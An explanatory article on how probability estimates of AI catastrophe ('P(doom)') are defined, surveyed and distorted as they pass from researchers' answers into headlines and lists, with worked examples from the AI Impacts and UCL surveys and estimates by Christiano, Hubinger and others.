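# How AI risk probabilities change as they spread, and what that does to public trust

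## What a probability of AI catastrophe says

A probability of AI catastrophe is a person or group's estimate, given as a percentage, of how likely artificial intelligence is to do humanity enormous and permanent harm, up to and including extinction. AI researchers, company executives, philosophers and forecasters give these estimates in surveys, papers, interviews and social media posts. The estimates range from zero to above 99%. People who follow the subject call an individual's estimate a P(doom), short for "probability of doom", as in "my P(doom) is 20%".

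In September 2026 these numbers reached a mass audience when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team (alignment means making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend), replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Axios explained that people inside a lab can use such a figure as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology. To outsiders, it sounded more like Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe.

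The comparison with flying conveys how the number sounds, but it is less useful for explaining where the number comes from. Most of what people know about the risk of flying comes from counting crashes, and there are no past human extinctions to count.

### Frequencies and degrees of belief

An analyst can work out how often flights crash by dividing the number of crashes in past years by the number of flights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* uses the name "finite frequentism" for the view that probability is this ratio, the share of cases in a group (the "reference class") in which the event actually happened. Two analysts who agree on the group and the records will get the same number.

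Counting outcomes works badly for events that happen only once. A fair coin tossed once has a record of either 0% or 100% heads. The result also depends on which group the analyst counts, so a man's chance of living to 80 changes if the analyst counts non-smokers or philosophy professors instead of all men. Richard von Mises, a leading frequentist, therefore held that "probability of death" has no meaning for a single person.

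Both problems are severe for human extinction. It has never happened, so the count is zero. An analyst could widen the group to include the extinctions of other species, or past causes of mass death, but AISafety.info's *What is "p(doom)"?*, an explainer by a team of AI safety specialists and volunteers, advises treating the resulting rates with caution. Estimates of the chance of extinction from AI therefore express a degree of belief rather than a frequency.

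The Italian actuary Bruno de Finetti gave the standard way to pin such a belief down. A person's probability for an event is the price that person would consider fair for a ticket paying one unit if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who is 20% confident that a team will win should see 20 cents as fair for a one-dollar ticket, which amounts to odds of 4 to 1 against, even if the two teams have never met. With extinction the bet is only a way of describing confidence, since no winner could collect. (That did not stop a man in Britain from placing a bet, during the solar eclipse of August 1999, that would have paid a million pounds if the world ended.)

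Degrees of belief still have to follow the rules of probability. Suppose Ann puts extinction by 2036 at 10% and extinction by 2100 at 5%. A bettor sells her a ticket that pays $1 if extinction happens by 2036, for 10 cents, and buys from her a ticket that pays $1 if it happens by 2100, for 5 cents. Whenever the 2036 ticket pays, the 2100 ticket does too, so Ann loses at least 5 cents whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. It shows that Ann's two numbers are inconsistent, but not whether either is too high or too low. Two people who put the same risk at 1% and 90% can each have consistent beliefs.

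Rain forecasts are an intermediate case between crash statistics and extinction estimates. No instrument measures the "true" chance of rain tomorrow, as the statistician David Spiegelhalter points out in *Probability Probably Doesn’t Exist* (Scientific American, 2024), so a forecaster's 70% depends on judgment and assumptions. But forecasters make these predictions constantly, so anyone can check whether it rained on about 70% of the days when they gave a 70% chance. Nobody can run that check on extinction estimates. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, puts the risk at 10% to 20% and has told CNN that anyone who gives such numbers is "really just making a wild guess" (quoted in Scribner, 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*). Whether an informed guess still carries information is a separate dispute.

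Many people misunderstand even a rain forecast. For *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked people in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what the forecast in the title means. Meteorologists mean that it rains after three out of ten days like today, but a majority gave that answer only in New York. In the European cities, the most common answer was that it would rain for 30% of the time, followed by rain across 30% of the area. The researchers attribute the confusion to single-event probabilities leaving open which class of events they refer to. Someone who made the same mistake about a 10% chance of extinction would expect a tenth of humanity to die.

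It is reasonable to use numbers anyway, because words are even vaguer. When an interviewer asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for her P(doom), she called herself an optimist. Asked whether that meant zero, she said it was more like 15%. AISafety.info uses the exchange to show how much disagreement the word "optimist" can hide.

### The five parts of an estimate

To interpret one of these figures, a reader needs to know the event, the horizon (the period the estimate covers), the condition (anything the estimate assumes, such as that someone has built human-level AI), who answered, and, if there were several answers, which statistic summarizes them.

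The event a probability refers to causes the most confusion. *Disambiguating Doom*, an early post on the forum LessWrong, distinguished five meanings of "doom", including the death of billions, human extinction, and "existential disaster", meaning the loss of much or all of the future's potential value. For example, a nuclear war could kill billions but leave survivors who rebuild, and a permanent dystopia could ruin the future without human extinction. Much writing on AI risk uses the existential sense, which includes outcomes where humans survive but permanently lose control of their future.

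People who expect nearly the same future can give very different values for P(doom) because they define doom differently. A commenter under King (2024), *Stop talking about p(doom)*, gave the example of Alice, whose P(doom) is 90%, and Bob, whose P(doom) is 5%. Alice means that humanity will probably lose power to AI, and she isn't especially worried about everyone dying. Bob puts the chance of humanity losing power at 95%, but he accepts that for the sake of progress and counts only killing as doom.

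The time horizon matters just as much. A 10% risk over ten years is about 1% a year. If that yearly risk stayed constant for a century, the total would be 65%. A 10% risk spread over a hundred years is only about 0.1% a year, or 1% in the first decade. King found that some people use P(doom) for periods of five to ten years and others for 80 to 200 years.

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that someone will build artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system about as capable as a person across most mental work) this century, and a 10% chance that AGI would cause extinction if it were built. If nothing else could cause extinction, the researcher's overall estimate for the century is 50% times 10%, or 5%. Asked "what is your P(doom)?", the researcher could honestly answer either 10% or 5%.

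So the sentence "there is a 10% chance of doom" can carry at least these claims:

| What the speaker may mean | What follows from it |
|---|---|
| AI kills everyone within ten years | About 1% a year, or 65% over a century at a constant yearly risk |
| AI kills everyone within a hundred years | About 0.1% a year, or 1% in the first decade |
| AI kills everyone if someone builds AGI | 5% overall, for a speaker who gives AGI even odds |
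| Humanity permanently loses control to AI, whether or not people survive | The chance of extinction could be anywhere from 0 to 10% |
| The middle answer in a survey was 10% | At least half the group said 10% or less, and some may have said 90% |

People also disagree about these claims for different reasons. A disagreement about the next ten years may depend on whether today's language models can lead to AGI at all. A disagreement about what happens after AGI depends on how quickly it would lead to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and how hard superintelligence would be to align. Two people who haven't settled which claim they mean can argue about the number without discussing these underlying questions.

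Hubinger's post meets this test fairly well. In the wording TechSpot reproduced, it put the chance that AI kills "all humans" at ">10% within the next decade". This is one person's estimate, not an average, and it gives a lower bound but no upper bound. He attached no condition, so the figure already includes his doubts about whether dangerous systems will arrive in time. He called the risk from current models low and said he worried about superintelligence emerging from AI that improves itself. Coxon's horizon, "the end of the decade", falls about six years before the end of Hubinger's "next decade", but Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) opened by saying that three Anthropic researchers had warned that AI could destroy humans "this decade".

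A chart by Scribner gives a more fully specified estimate, taken from a survey of 272 experts by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. The experts judged how likely AI was to cause catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 if business continued on its current path, and the highest-rated risk was dangerous AI capabilities, at 21.5%. Hinton's 10% to 20% appears further down the same article. Catastrophic harm includes much that falls short of the extinction Hinton had in mind, but a reader comparing the two figures could easily conclude that the experts were more pessimistic than he was.

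### Ten answers and three headlines

To illustrate the choice of statistic, suppose a survey asks ten people for the probability that AI will cause human extinction this century, and they answer 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20 and 90%.

The median estimate is the middle of the ordered list. With ten answers that is the point halfway between the fifth and the sixth, and since both are 5, the median is 5%. The mean is the sum divided by the number of people: 143 divided by 10, or 14.3%. Four of the ten gave 10% or more, so the share of respondents at or above that level is 40%. Three newspapers could now print the following:

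- Experts put risk of human extinction from AI at 5%
- Experts see 14% chance that AI will wipe out humanity
- Four in ten experts see at least a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity

All three are correct. The first is so far from the second because one person answered 90, which is most of the 143-point total. Without that person, the mean falls to 5.9%, while the median stays at 5%. These numbers are invented, but the median and mean were also far apart in the 2023 survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts.

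The third headline uses a different unit, since its 40% is a percentage of people. A hurried reader who remembers only "40%" and "AI wiping out humanity" will take it as the probability of extinction, though only one of the ten respondents put the risk that high. Someone also chose the 10% cutoff. The share of respondents who put the risk at 5% or more is 60%, and the share who put it at 50% or more is 10%. An editor who wanted to calm readers could report, just as accurately, that six in ten experts put the risk at 5% or lower.

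Which of these statistics is best depends on the purpose. The median describes a typical respondent, and extreme answers barely affect it. Someone who trusted all ten people equally and needed a single number to act on could reasonably use the mean. But both leave out what is arguably the main finding, that ten people's answers to the same question ranged from 0 to 90.

### From forum shorthand to general news

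The term "p(doom)" probably dates from May 2009, when the programmer Tim Tyler used it in a comment on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in reasoning and, increasingly, in AI risk. Tyler, a skeptic, was discussing predictions of the end of the world in general. He asked why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom), and suggested attention-seeking as one reason. The forum's regulars and AI safety researchers later adopted the term as shorthand among people who already knew roughly what the others meant.

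General readers began to see the term "p(doom)" in 2023. OpenAI had released GPT-4 that March, and Hinton and fellow AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio had begun to warn publicly about AI. Australia's ABC News explained the term in July, and the New York Times followed on December 6. Within a day, Fast Company had published *P(doom) is AI’s latest apocalypse metric. Here’s how to calculate your score* (2023), and Business Insider had published *What's your (p)doom?* (2023). The Business Insider article quoted the Times and told readers that a high score makes a person a "doomer", so a shorthand for comparing assumptions was now also being used to label people.

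Not everyone welcomed this. Weeks later King, a member of the community that worries about AI risk, wanted to drop the term, partly because it was ambiguous and partly because using it had come to signal membership in that community. The Spectator's *The AI apocalypse is the least of our worries* called it a "pseudo-scientific" way for people to express how strongly they believe something. The article is right that the number expresses strength of belief, but the number misleads mainly when a reader takes it for a measurement.

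### The usual route of a figure

A figure typically starts in a paper or a spoken remark. A press office, a campaign group or the speaker then puts it into a press release or a post, and reporters build news stories on that. Someone copies the number into a list or a summary, and social media users share it from there as a single line or a screenshot. Steps can be skipped or happen in a different order. Hubinger's estimate, for example, began on social media and went straight into the news. Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* kept both "over 10%" and the decade in its headline. The headline of Shulman (2026), *Anthropic researcher quits over safety concerns*, gave a "10% chance AI will kill all humans", without "over" or the decade, although the article's first sentence restored "greater-than-10%". Lists lose more detail because each person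 gets one cell. An earlier version of Wikipedia's *P(doom)* gave thirty people's figures in a single column and listed Bengio at 50%. A note underneath traced that number to his estimates for separate steps, one of which was a 50% chance of AI reaching human-level capabilities within a decade. His overall figure was about 20%, and the list's editors have since changed the entry to match.

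## How survey answers lose their questions

Wikipedia's old entry for Bengio is an example of extraction, or repeating a figure without the question, sample, time horizon or condition it came with. Extraction can happen without dishonesty or arithmetic mistakes, and it is easy to miss because the number is still correct. To detect it, a reader has to find the original question and check whether the new sentence follows from the answers.

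Two surveys of AI researchers are good test cases because people have quoted them for opposite purposes. AI Impacts asked researchers how likely AI was to end in catastrophe, and campaigners used the answers to raise alarm. Commentators who wanted to reassure people quoted a survey by a team at University College London (UCL), which asked researchers what worried them most.

### What AI Impacts asked in 2022

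AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In the summer of 2022, it emailed about 4,271 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences. It received 738 responses, some of them partial, a response rate of 17% (AI Impacts, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022). In the questionnaire, AI Impacts warned that many questions involved substantial uncertainty and asked respondents for their "current best guesses".

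For one question, respondents had to assume that there would eventually be "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% among five long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median estimate for "extremely bad" was 5% and the mean was 14%. Of the people who answered, 48% gave it at least a 10% chance, and 25% gave it no chance.

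"Extremely bad" could cover many things, so the survey's leader, Katja Grace, added two questions that were more explicit and gave each to a different random group of respondents. One group gave the probability that "future AI advances" would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median of its 149 answers was 5%. The other group gave the probability of the same outcome from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", with a median of 10% across 162 answers.

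Those medians are in the wrong order. Every case in which humanity dies out because it failed to control AI is also a case in which AI advances caused extinction, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. One person who gave both answers would be as inconsistent as Ann with her two bets, but here different people answered each question. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) treats the result as a curiosity that might have arisen because the two groups were different people and the median was close to the divide between 5% and 10%. AI Impacts also suggested the representativeness heuristic, the tendency to find a more detailed story more probable. The second question is more detailed because it supplies a cause, which respondents to the first had to think of themselves.

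### "Half of AI researchers"

The 162 answers became famous in March 2023 through *The AI Dilemma*, a talk by Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, two co-founders of the Center for Humane Technology. They had given it to heads of institutions and large media organizations in New York, Washington and San Francisco. According to the first takeaway on the Center's page for the talk, half of AI researchers put the chance of human extinction at "10% or greater", with people's failure to control AI as the cause.

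Harris and Raskin kept more of the question than many later retellings did. They correctly included "10% or greater" and the inability to control AI. But their sentence omits disempowerment, which was half of the outcome respondents were judging, so a researcher who expected humanity to survive under permanent machine rule now counts as predicting extinction. The sample has also changed. "Half" was 81 of 162 people, according to *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, a rebuttal by Sundin, a writer for the site Warp News.

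A month later, in the Time article *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2023) used the figure to compare AI to an asteroid that half of all astronomers gave at least a 10% chance of wiping out humanity. He first attributed the figure to "a recent survey" and linked to it, but he left out the failure to control AI and disempowerment. When he repeated the claim further down, he also left out the survey and changed "half of AI researchers" to "half of all AI researchers". The asteroid comparison also makes the figure sound more like a measurement than it was, because astronomers can calculate an orbit from observations, while AI Impacts had asked for best guesses.

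Other writers changed the claim in ways that Harris and Tegmark had not. Manila Bulletin's *The dark side of AI* (2023) attributed the belief to researchers whom Harris and Raskin "spoke to", though the researchers had answered an emailed questionnaire. BroBible's *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go* left the 10% out of its headline, though the article quoted Harris in full. Without the 10%, "could" covers any chance above zero, and far more than half of the respondents might agree. The historian Yuval Noah Harari had written in the New York Times of over 700 top academics. Sundin pointed out that this is roughly the number who answered any part of the survey.

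The word "half" is fairly accurate. Of the 559 researchers who answered the broader question, 48% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, uses that figure and keeps the words "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". It still calls the researchers "attendees" of the conferences and gives their number as 738, but a reader can tell what they were judging. A campaigner could therefore have made nearly as strong a claim without saying that the researchers meant extinction alone.

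### The 4% response rate and other objections

Sundin dismissed the claim mainly because he concluded that the question had a response rate of 4%. He got this figure by dividing the 162 answers by the 4,271 people contacted.

The division is correct, but the result isn't a response rate, which is the share of people who answered a question out of those who received it. To keep the survey short, AI Impacts had given each extinction question to only a random part of its respondents. Sundin in effect counted the other 576 as refusing a question that most of them had probably never seen. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies to critics and reports that in 2023, when the design was very similar, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, on average. That year, 2,637 of the 2,778 respondents (95%) answered one of the three extinction questions.

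Random assignment makes a result less precise but doesn't bias it. With 162 answers, a share of 50% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. That is a good reason not to rely on the difference between 45% and 55%, but it doesn't make the answers worthless. Sundin's 4% is itself an example of extraction, because he took a count of answers and left out how AI Impacts had assigned the question.

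The 17% is a real response rate and a more serious problem. Suppose half of the 738 people who replied would put the risk at 10% or more. If everyone who didn't reply would put it lower, the share among all 4,271 would be only 9%. If they would all put it at 10% or more, the share would be 91%. Neither extreme is plausible, but the replies alone can't show where the true share lies between them, because they don't show whether the people who didn't reply think differently from those who did.

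People alarmed about AI may be more likely to answer a survey about it, and AI Impacts has tried to check whether this skewed its results. Its 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. It also paid respondents $50 so that people with no special interest would take part. The best evidence comes from respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have joined out of alarm, and their median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents.

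That check doesn't help much with skeptics who didn't take the survey. One of them was Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who says in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he read the questions and declined. Grace knows of a few such cases and doubts that there are many. In 2024 she invited people who had turned the survey down to give their reasons, but only twelve did, which is too few to settle whether she is right. Two of them mentioned consequences they feared from such research.

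Dietterich objected mainly to the framing. Some of the questions tell respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built, which not every researcher takes for granted, and he argued that almost any answer to such questions could support an alarming conclusion. He is right about the question on long-run effects, and a headline that omits the assumption misreports the result. But the explicit extinction questions don't contain that assumption, and their median answers were no lower. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam who regretted taking part, objected that the survey never specified how extinction would happen. His objection is harder to answer, because two respondents who both wrote 5% may have had quite different events in mind.

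It is also unclear whether people can express small chances as percentages. In one experiment that AI Impacts discusses, people gave extinction probabilities almost a million times lower when the experimenters first offered examples of rare events and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Grace replies that someone who means one in a million would more naturally write 0% or 1% than 5%. She concedes that researchers' predictions often change with the wording of the question, and advises treating them as rough estimates.

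Critics have also pointed out that AI Impacts has received funding from organizations connected with effective altruism, a movement that counts extinction from AI among its main concerns. Grace answers that funding for such work is easy to find and that much of the money raised specifically for the survey goes to respondents, to reduce bias. Anyone who doubts her motives can still recompute the medians, because AI Impacts published its 2022 questionnaire and the anonymized answers. If funders influenced the survey, they more likely affected the decision to ask about extinction than the answers. Grace defended that decision to Scientific American by saying that at least one survey should ask.

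Her most important concession is about the word "extinction". AI Impacts says it isn't clear how much of the probability respondents meant for literal extinction, and that there is some evidence the share is low. It also says that shortening the result to "risk of extinction", as Harris and Tegmark had done, can mislead.

### 2,778 researchers and a chance of 5%

In October 2023 AI Impacts repeated the survey with authors from six publication venues instead of two. It wrote to about 20,000 people, and 2,778 responded. It also added a version of the extinction question covering the next hundred years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, presents the results and appeared in a journal in October 2025.

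| Outcome that respondents judged | 2022: answers and median | 2023: answers and median | Share giving at least 10% in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run effect, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 559; 5% | 2,704; 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI advances | 149; 5% | 1,321; 5% | 47% |
| Extinction or severe disempowerment from inability to control AI | 162; 10% | 661; 10% | 51% |
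| Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI advances within 100 years | not asked | 655; 5% | 41% |

The question about control again had the higher median, and the last column helps explain why. If 47% of a group answer at least 10%, the median is just under the 10% mark, where people who prefer round numbers will often write 5%. If 51% do, the median is 10%. A difference of four percentage points, small enough to be chance, therefore doubles the median. Whether a headline says researchers put the risk at 5% or 10% depends heavily on which question the reporter picked.

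Even the paper contains a slip of this kind. In one passage, Grace and colleagues write that between 41% and 51% of respondents estimated a "greater than 10%" chance, but they use "at least" in the abstract. "At least" must be right, because if 51% had given more than 10% on the control question, its median would have been above 10%, and it was not.

The survey's most reassuring figure also came from the question about long-run effects, where 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. The same person can belong to this group and to the 38% who put at least a 10% chance on an extremely bad outcome. For example, someone who gives 60% to the two good outcomes, 20% to a neutral one, 10% to a bad one and 10% to an extremely bad one counts as an optimist but also sees a one-in-ten chance of something like extinction. A writer who quotes only the 68% leaves out that nearly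 half of these optimists (48%), or about a third of all respondents, gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

News stories appeared in January 2024, when the paper was still a preprint. The Washington Examiner ran the most careful headline, *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024). It roughly keeps the condition, and "5% or greater" fits the 58% of respondents who gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, but it narrows that outcome to extinction.

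Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* omits both the condition and the "or greater". Its first sentence gives a 5% chance that AI will "become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity", but the question about losing control had a median of 10%. The article later says that roughly half of the optimists gave extinction a "non-zero" chance. In fact, half gave it at least a 5% chance, so the share above zero must be at least as large. Despite the alarming headline, both errors made the researchers sound less worried than they were.

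IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) presented the same 5% as good news, opening with "Phew" and reporting that experts "only" offered an average estimate of 5%. The 5% was the median. The mean, which most readers understand by "average", was 9% for an extremely bad outcome.

A reader who sees only "5%" and "AI researchers" can make a bigger mistake and think that about 5% of researchers foresaw extinction. A hurried reader could make the opposite mistake with the ten invented answers and take a share of people for a probability. Five percent of the 2,778 respondents is about 140 people, but about 1,570 gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Someone who misread the 5% would think that a small minority of respondents saw a serious risk, when more than half did. They might also think this minority was sure of extinction, though a typical respondent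 who worried about it thought it unlikely.

A present-tense headline about what AI researchers believe doesn't show how old their answers are. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but its FAQ, written after the 2023 paper had appeared in the journal, still described the new results as "coming soon", so the answers from October 2023 were the latest available. Opinions in this field can change a good deal in little more than a year. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance moved from 2060 to 2047.

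### The 3% who named existential risk

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at UCL (2026) argue that asking researchers for probabilities is the wrong approach. They say the AI Impacts questions treat researchers as if they had privileged access to the future and reveal little about how diverse and uncertain their views are. This criticism is fair when applied to the median alone, but less so when applied to the full results, which range from a large group at 0% to people who thought catastrophe more likely than not.

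The UCL survey included an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" An open question shows what comes to mind unprompted, while a question that mentions extinction puts the idea in front of people who might never have raised it. The team sorted the 3,718 answers into categories by hand. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk had 3.4%, or about 126 people.

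The categories are narrower than they sound. Worries about alignment and control had a separate category with 4.0%, and the team's example is making high-stakes decisions with AI "without knowing that is aligned with our interests". That problem is why many researchers fear extinction. An answer could go into as many as three categories, so the extinction and alignment categories may overlap, and together they cover between 4.0% and 7.4% of the answers. Human disempowerment, which AI Impacts had counted alongside extinction, was another category with 1.0%.

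The sample has its own weaknesses. The team invited 99,516 authors of AI papers in June and July 2024. Of these, 7,595 started the survey and 5,318 finished it. The team analyzed the 4,260 completed surveys from people who had ticked a consent form. The response rate is 7.6%, 5.3% or 4.3%, depending on which of these groups is counted. O'Donovan and colleagues report the first figure, and AI Impacts reports the last in arguing that its own survey is sounder. All three rates are lower than the response rate of either AI Impacts survey, and O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are unlikely to be perfectly representative.

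The meaning of the answers began to change in the research team's own writing. The paper's main text says that 3% of researchers were "most worried" about existential risk, which is accurate. Its abstract says that only 3% "prioritise" existential risks, which sounds like a judgment about what deserves attention. Some months before the paper came out, Karanam, the team member who did most of the sorting, had written a post with a stronger title, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*. The survey can't support that conclusion because it didn't ask respondents whether they were concerned about existential risk. The post itself qualifies the title, noting that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story" and that a larger group worried about control or alignment.

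By April 2026 the figure had spread to an Intelligibberish article titled *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse*. The subheading correctly says that almost nobody ranked existential risk as their "top concern", but the headline is wrong because it leaves out "top". A homeowner who worries most about the mortgage may still think a fire is likely enough to insure against. The article also calls the respondents "the people actually building the systems", but 77% of them worked at universities or research organizations, and the sample included social scientists who study AI.

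The 3% and the 5% are compatible because they measure different things. The 3% is the share of respondents who named existential risk when they could name only one worry. The 5% is the median probability that respondents gave when asked for an estimate. A researcher can honestly and consistently answer "misinformation" in the UCL survey and "5%" in the AI Impacts survey, since it is reasonable to worry most about a harm that is already happening while giving a far worse one a one-in-twenty chance.

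In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 of the researchers in AI Impacts' survey how much concern eleven possible harms deserved over the next thirty years. False information ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals ranked seventh. These researchers were part of the group whose median estimate of the probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5%.

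## How personal estimates are rounded and merged

Personal estimates are harder to check than survey results because they rarely come with a questionnaire that readers can look up. Usually an interviewer asks a researcher for a number, and the researcher thinks of one while talking, often giving a range or adding a "maybe". People who repeat these estimates drop the context, as they do with surveys, but they also round the numbers and merge them.

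Rounding replaces a loose figure with a simpler one, as when "10 to 20%" becomes "20%" or "more than 10%" becomes "10%". Unlike extraction, which only removes a number's description, rounding changes the number itself, even if the description survives. Merging treats estimates of different events or time horizons as measurements of one quantity, for example by ranking one person's estimate of the chance of human extinction against another's estimate of the chance that AI takes control. A writer can quote both estimates correctly and still merge them. Extraction makes merging easier because two percentages without descriptions look alike.

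Rounding often does no harm. If a speaker who said 46% could as easily have said 50%, a reporter who writes 50% loses no information. Reporters need to be more careful with limits. Someone who says "more than 10%" may believe 11% or 60%, so a reporter who writes "10%" gives a number lower than any the speaker could have meant.

### Paul Christiano's two answers

Paul Christiano once led the OpenAI team that worked on aligning language models. In April 2023, while running a nonprofit called the Alignment Research Center, he was a guest on the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless. Nine minutes into the almost two-hour episode, *How to Solve AI Alignment with Paul Christiano*, the hosts asked how likely he thought it was that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, as the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky expects.

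Christiano gave two answers, the second much broader than the first. He put the chance of an AI takeover with "many" or "most" humans dead at something like 10% to 20%. He then said he expected change to speed up greatly within about a year of the first really important AI systems, so many other troubles would "feel like AI problems" because they came so soon afterward. Counting those as well, he said, "maybe you're getting more up to a 50/50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reaches human level.

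Hoffman, one of the hosts, took the first answer as the main one. In *Why you need to listen to our conversation with Paul Christiano*, he told subscribers that Christiano saw a 10% to 20% chance of misaligned AI leading to catastrophe. Other listeners mixed up the two answers, and on April 27 Christiano published a post to clear up the confusion, with separate estimates for AI takeover, the death of most humans, and humanity ruining its future in any way.

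Newspapers covered the story six days after that post. In the Independent's *ChatGPT creator says there's 50% chance AI ends in 'doom'*, Cuthbertson (2023) left out the 10% to 20% and wrote that Christiano saw a significant chance of "the destruction of humanity". The headline also inflated Christiano's credentials, since he had left OpenAI in 2021, before the company released ChatGPT. Business Insider's *Ex-OpenAI researcher says there's a 50% chance AI development could end in 'doom'* (2023) also had 50% in its headline but gave both answers in the text. TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?*, which was based on the Business Insider article, gave both answers too.

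Two other reporters used the narrower answer. Bove (2023), in *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’*, kept the whole range and included the takeover and the "many or most" deaths in the Fortune headline. Al-Sibai, in *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There’s a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*, rounded the range up to 20%. Readers could therefore learn that the same man, in the same interview, had put the danger at 50%, 20%, or 10% to 20%.

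| Event | Estimate in Christiano's post | Closest headline |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over, whether or not people die | 22% | none |
| Most humans die because of an AI takeover | 11% | 10 to 20% (Bove) |
| Most humans die for any reason, within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 20% (Al-Sibai) |
| Humanity irreversibly ruins its future in any way, within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 50% (Cuthbertson, Business Insider, TechRadar) |

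Christiano used "powerful AI" to mean AI that makes human labor obsolete. His 46% is the sum of 22% for takeover, 9% for most people dying some other way, such as in a more destructive war, and 15% for other permanent mistakes made while technology is changing very fast, such as creating a lasting dystopia. Most people die in outcomes that make up 20 of the 46 points (11 from takeovers and 9 from other causes). The other 26 points, more than half of the total, are for outcomes in which most people are still alive ten years after powerful AI arrives.

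The 50% in the headlines was a fair rounding of a real estimate. Christiano wrote that he might say 50% one day and 33% or 66% the next, and that readers should treat his numbers as having half a significant figure. The problem was that readers could mistake which event the 50% described. A reader of the Independent who pictured machines killing most of humanity would have come away with a figure more than four times the 11% Christiano gave for that event. Even the 11% isn't an estimate of extinction, because by "most humans" he meant more than half.

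Christiano's figures also account for people trying to prevent a takeover. In the discussion under the post, he put the chance of a takeover at about 50% if nobody tried to prevent one. Someone who reads "Christiano: 50%" can't tell whether it means a ruined future with precautions or an AI takeover without them. Christiano advised readers not to defer to any of these numbers, including the only one related to his day job, a 15% chance that humans build AI systems that take over.

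### Lists of P(doom) values

A month before the interview, Scott Alexander had listed Christiano at 10% to 20% on his blog, Astral Codex Ten (2023). In March 2026, Wikipedia listed him at 50%, citing the Independent article without explaining what the figure meant. The two figures differed mainly because each list used a different one of Christiano's answers, but a reader who compared them would have concluded that he had become much more pessimistic.

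More than three years late, the editors added a note that separates Christiano's estimates and links to his post. The note contains a smaller error, because it gives about 20% for "human extinction" where Christiano had written that most humans would die.

Alexander listed Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, at 50% but warned that the number was for "a somewhat related question". Wikipedia used to list 50% without any warning. The entry now gives 10–90%, based on a 2022 post in which Karnofsky considered what would happen if someone developed transformative AI very soon. He wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover under 10% or over 90%. The editors turned this opinion about how confident other people should be into his own estimate and left out the "very soon" condition.

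The dates can mislead too. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave his range of roughly 5% to 50% in a written interview in 2011. The current list dates it to May 23, 2025, the day an editor looked up the page. A reader would naturally assume that Legg had taken into account the fourteen years of AI progress in between.

PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, keeps a rival *List of p(doom) values*. In the introduction, PauseAI warns that people define doom differently and often give no time horizon, "which makes comparing a bit difficult". It still puts everyone's estimates on a single scale, alongside figures for a gunshot wound to the chest, a year of weekly BASE jumping and the yearly risk of a shark attack.

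PauseAI's list also includes Russian roulette, once with one pull of the trigger and once with ten. One pull of a six-shooter with one bullet has a one in six chance of killing, or about 17%. That figure follows from the number of chambers, while the entries near it are degrees of belief. To rank the entries, PauseAI also has to reduce ranges to single numbers. The best-known estimate from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is a range of 10% to 25%, which includes 17%. He appears just above the single pull, where the midpoint of his range (17.5%) would put him.

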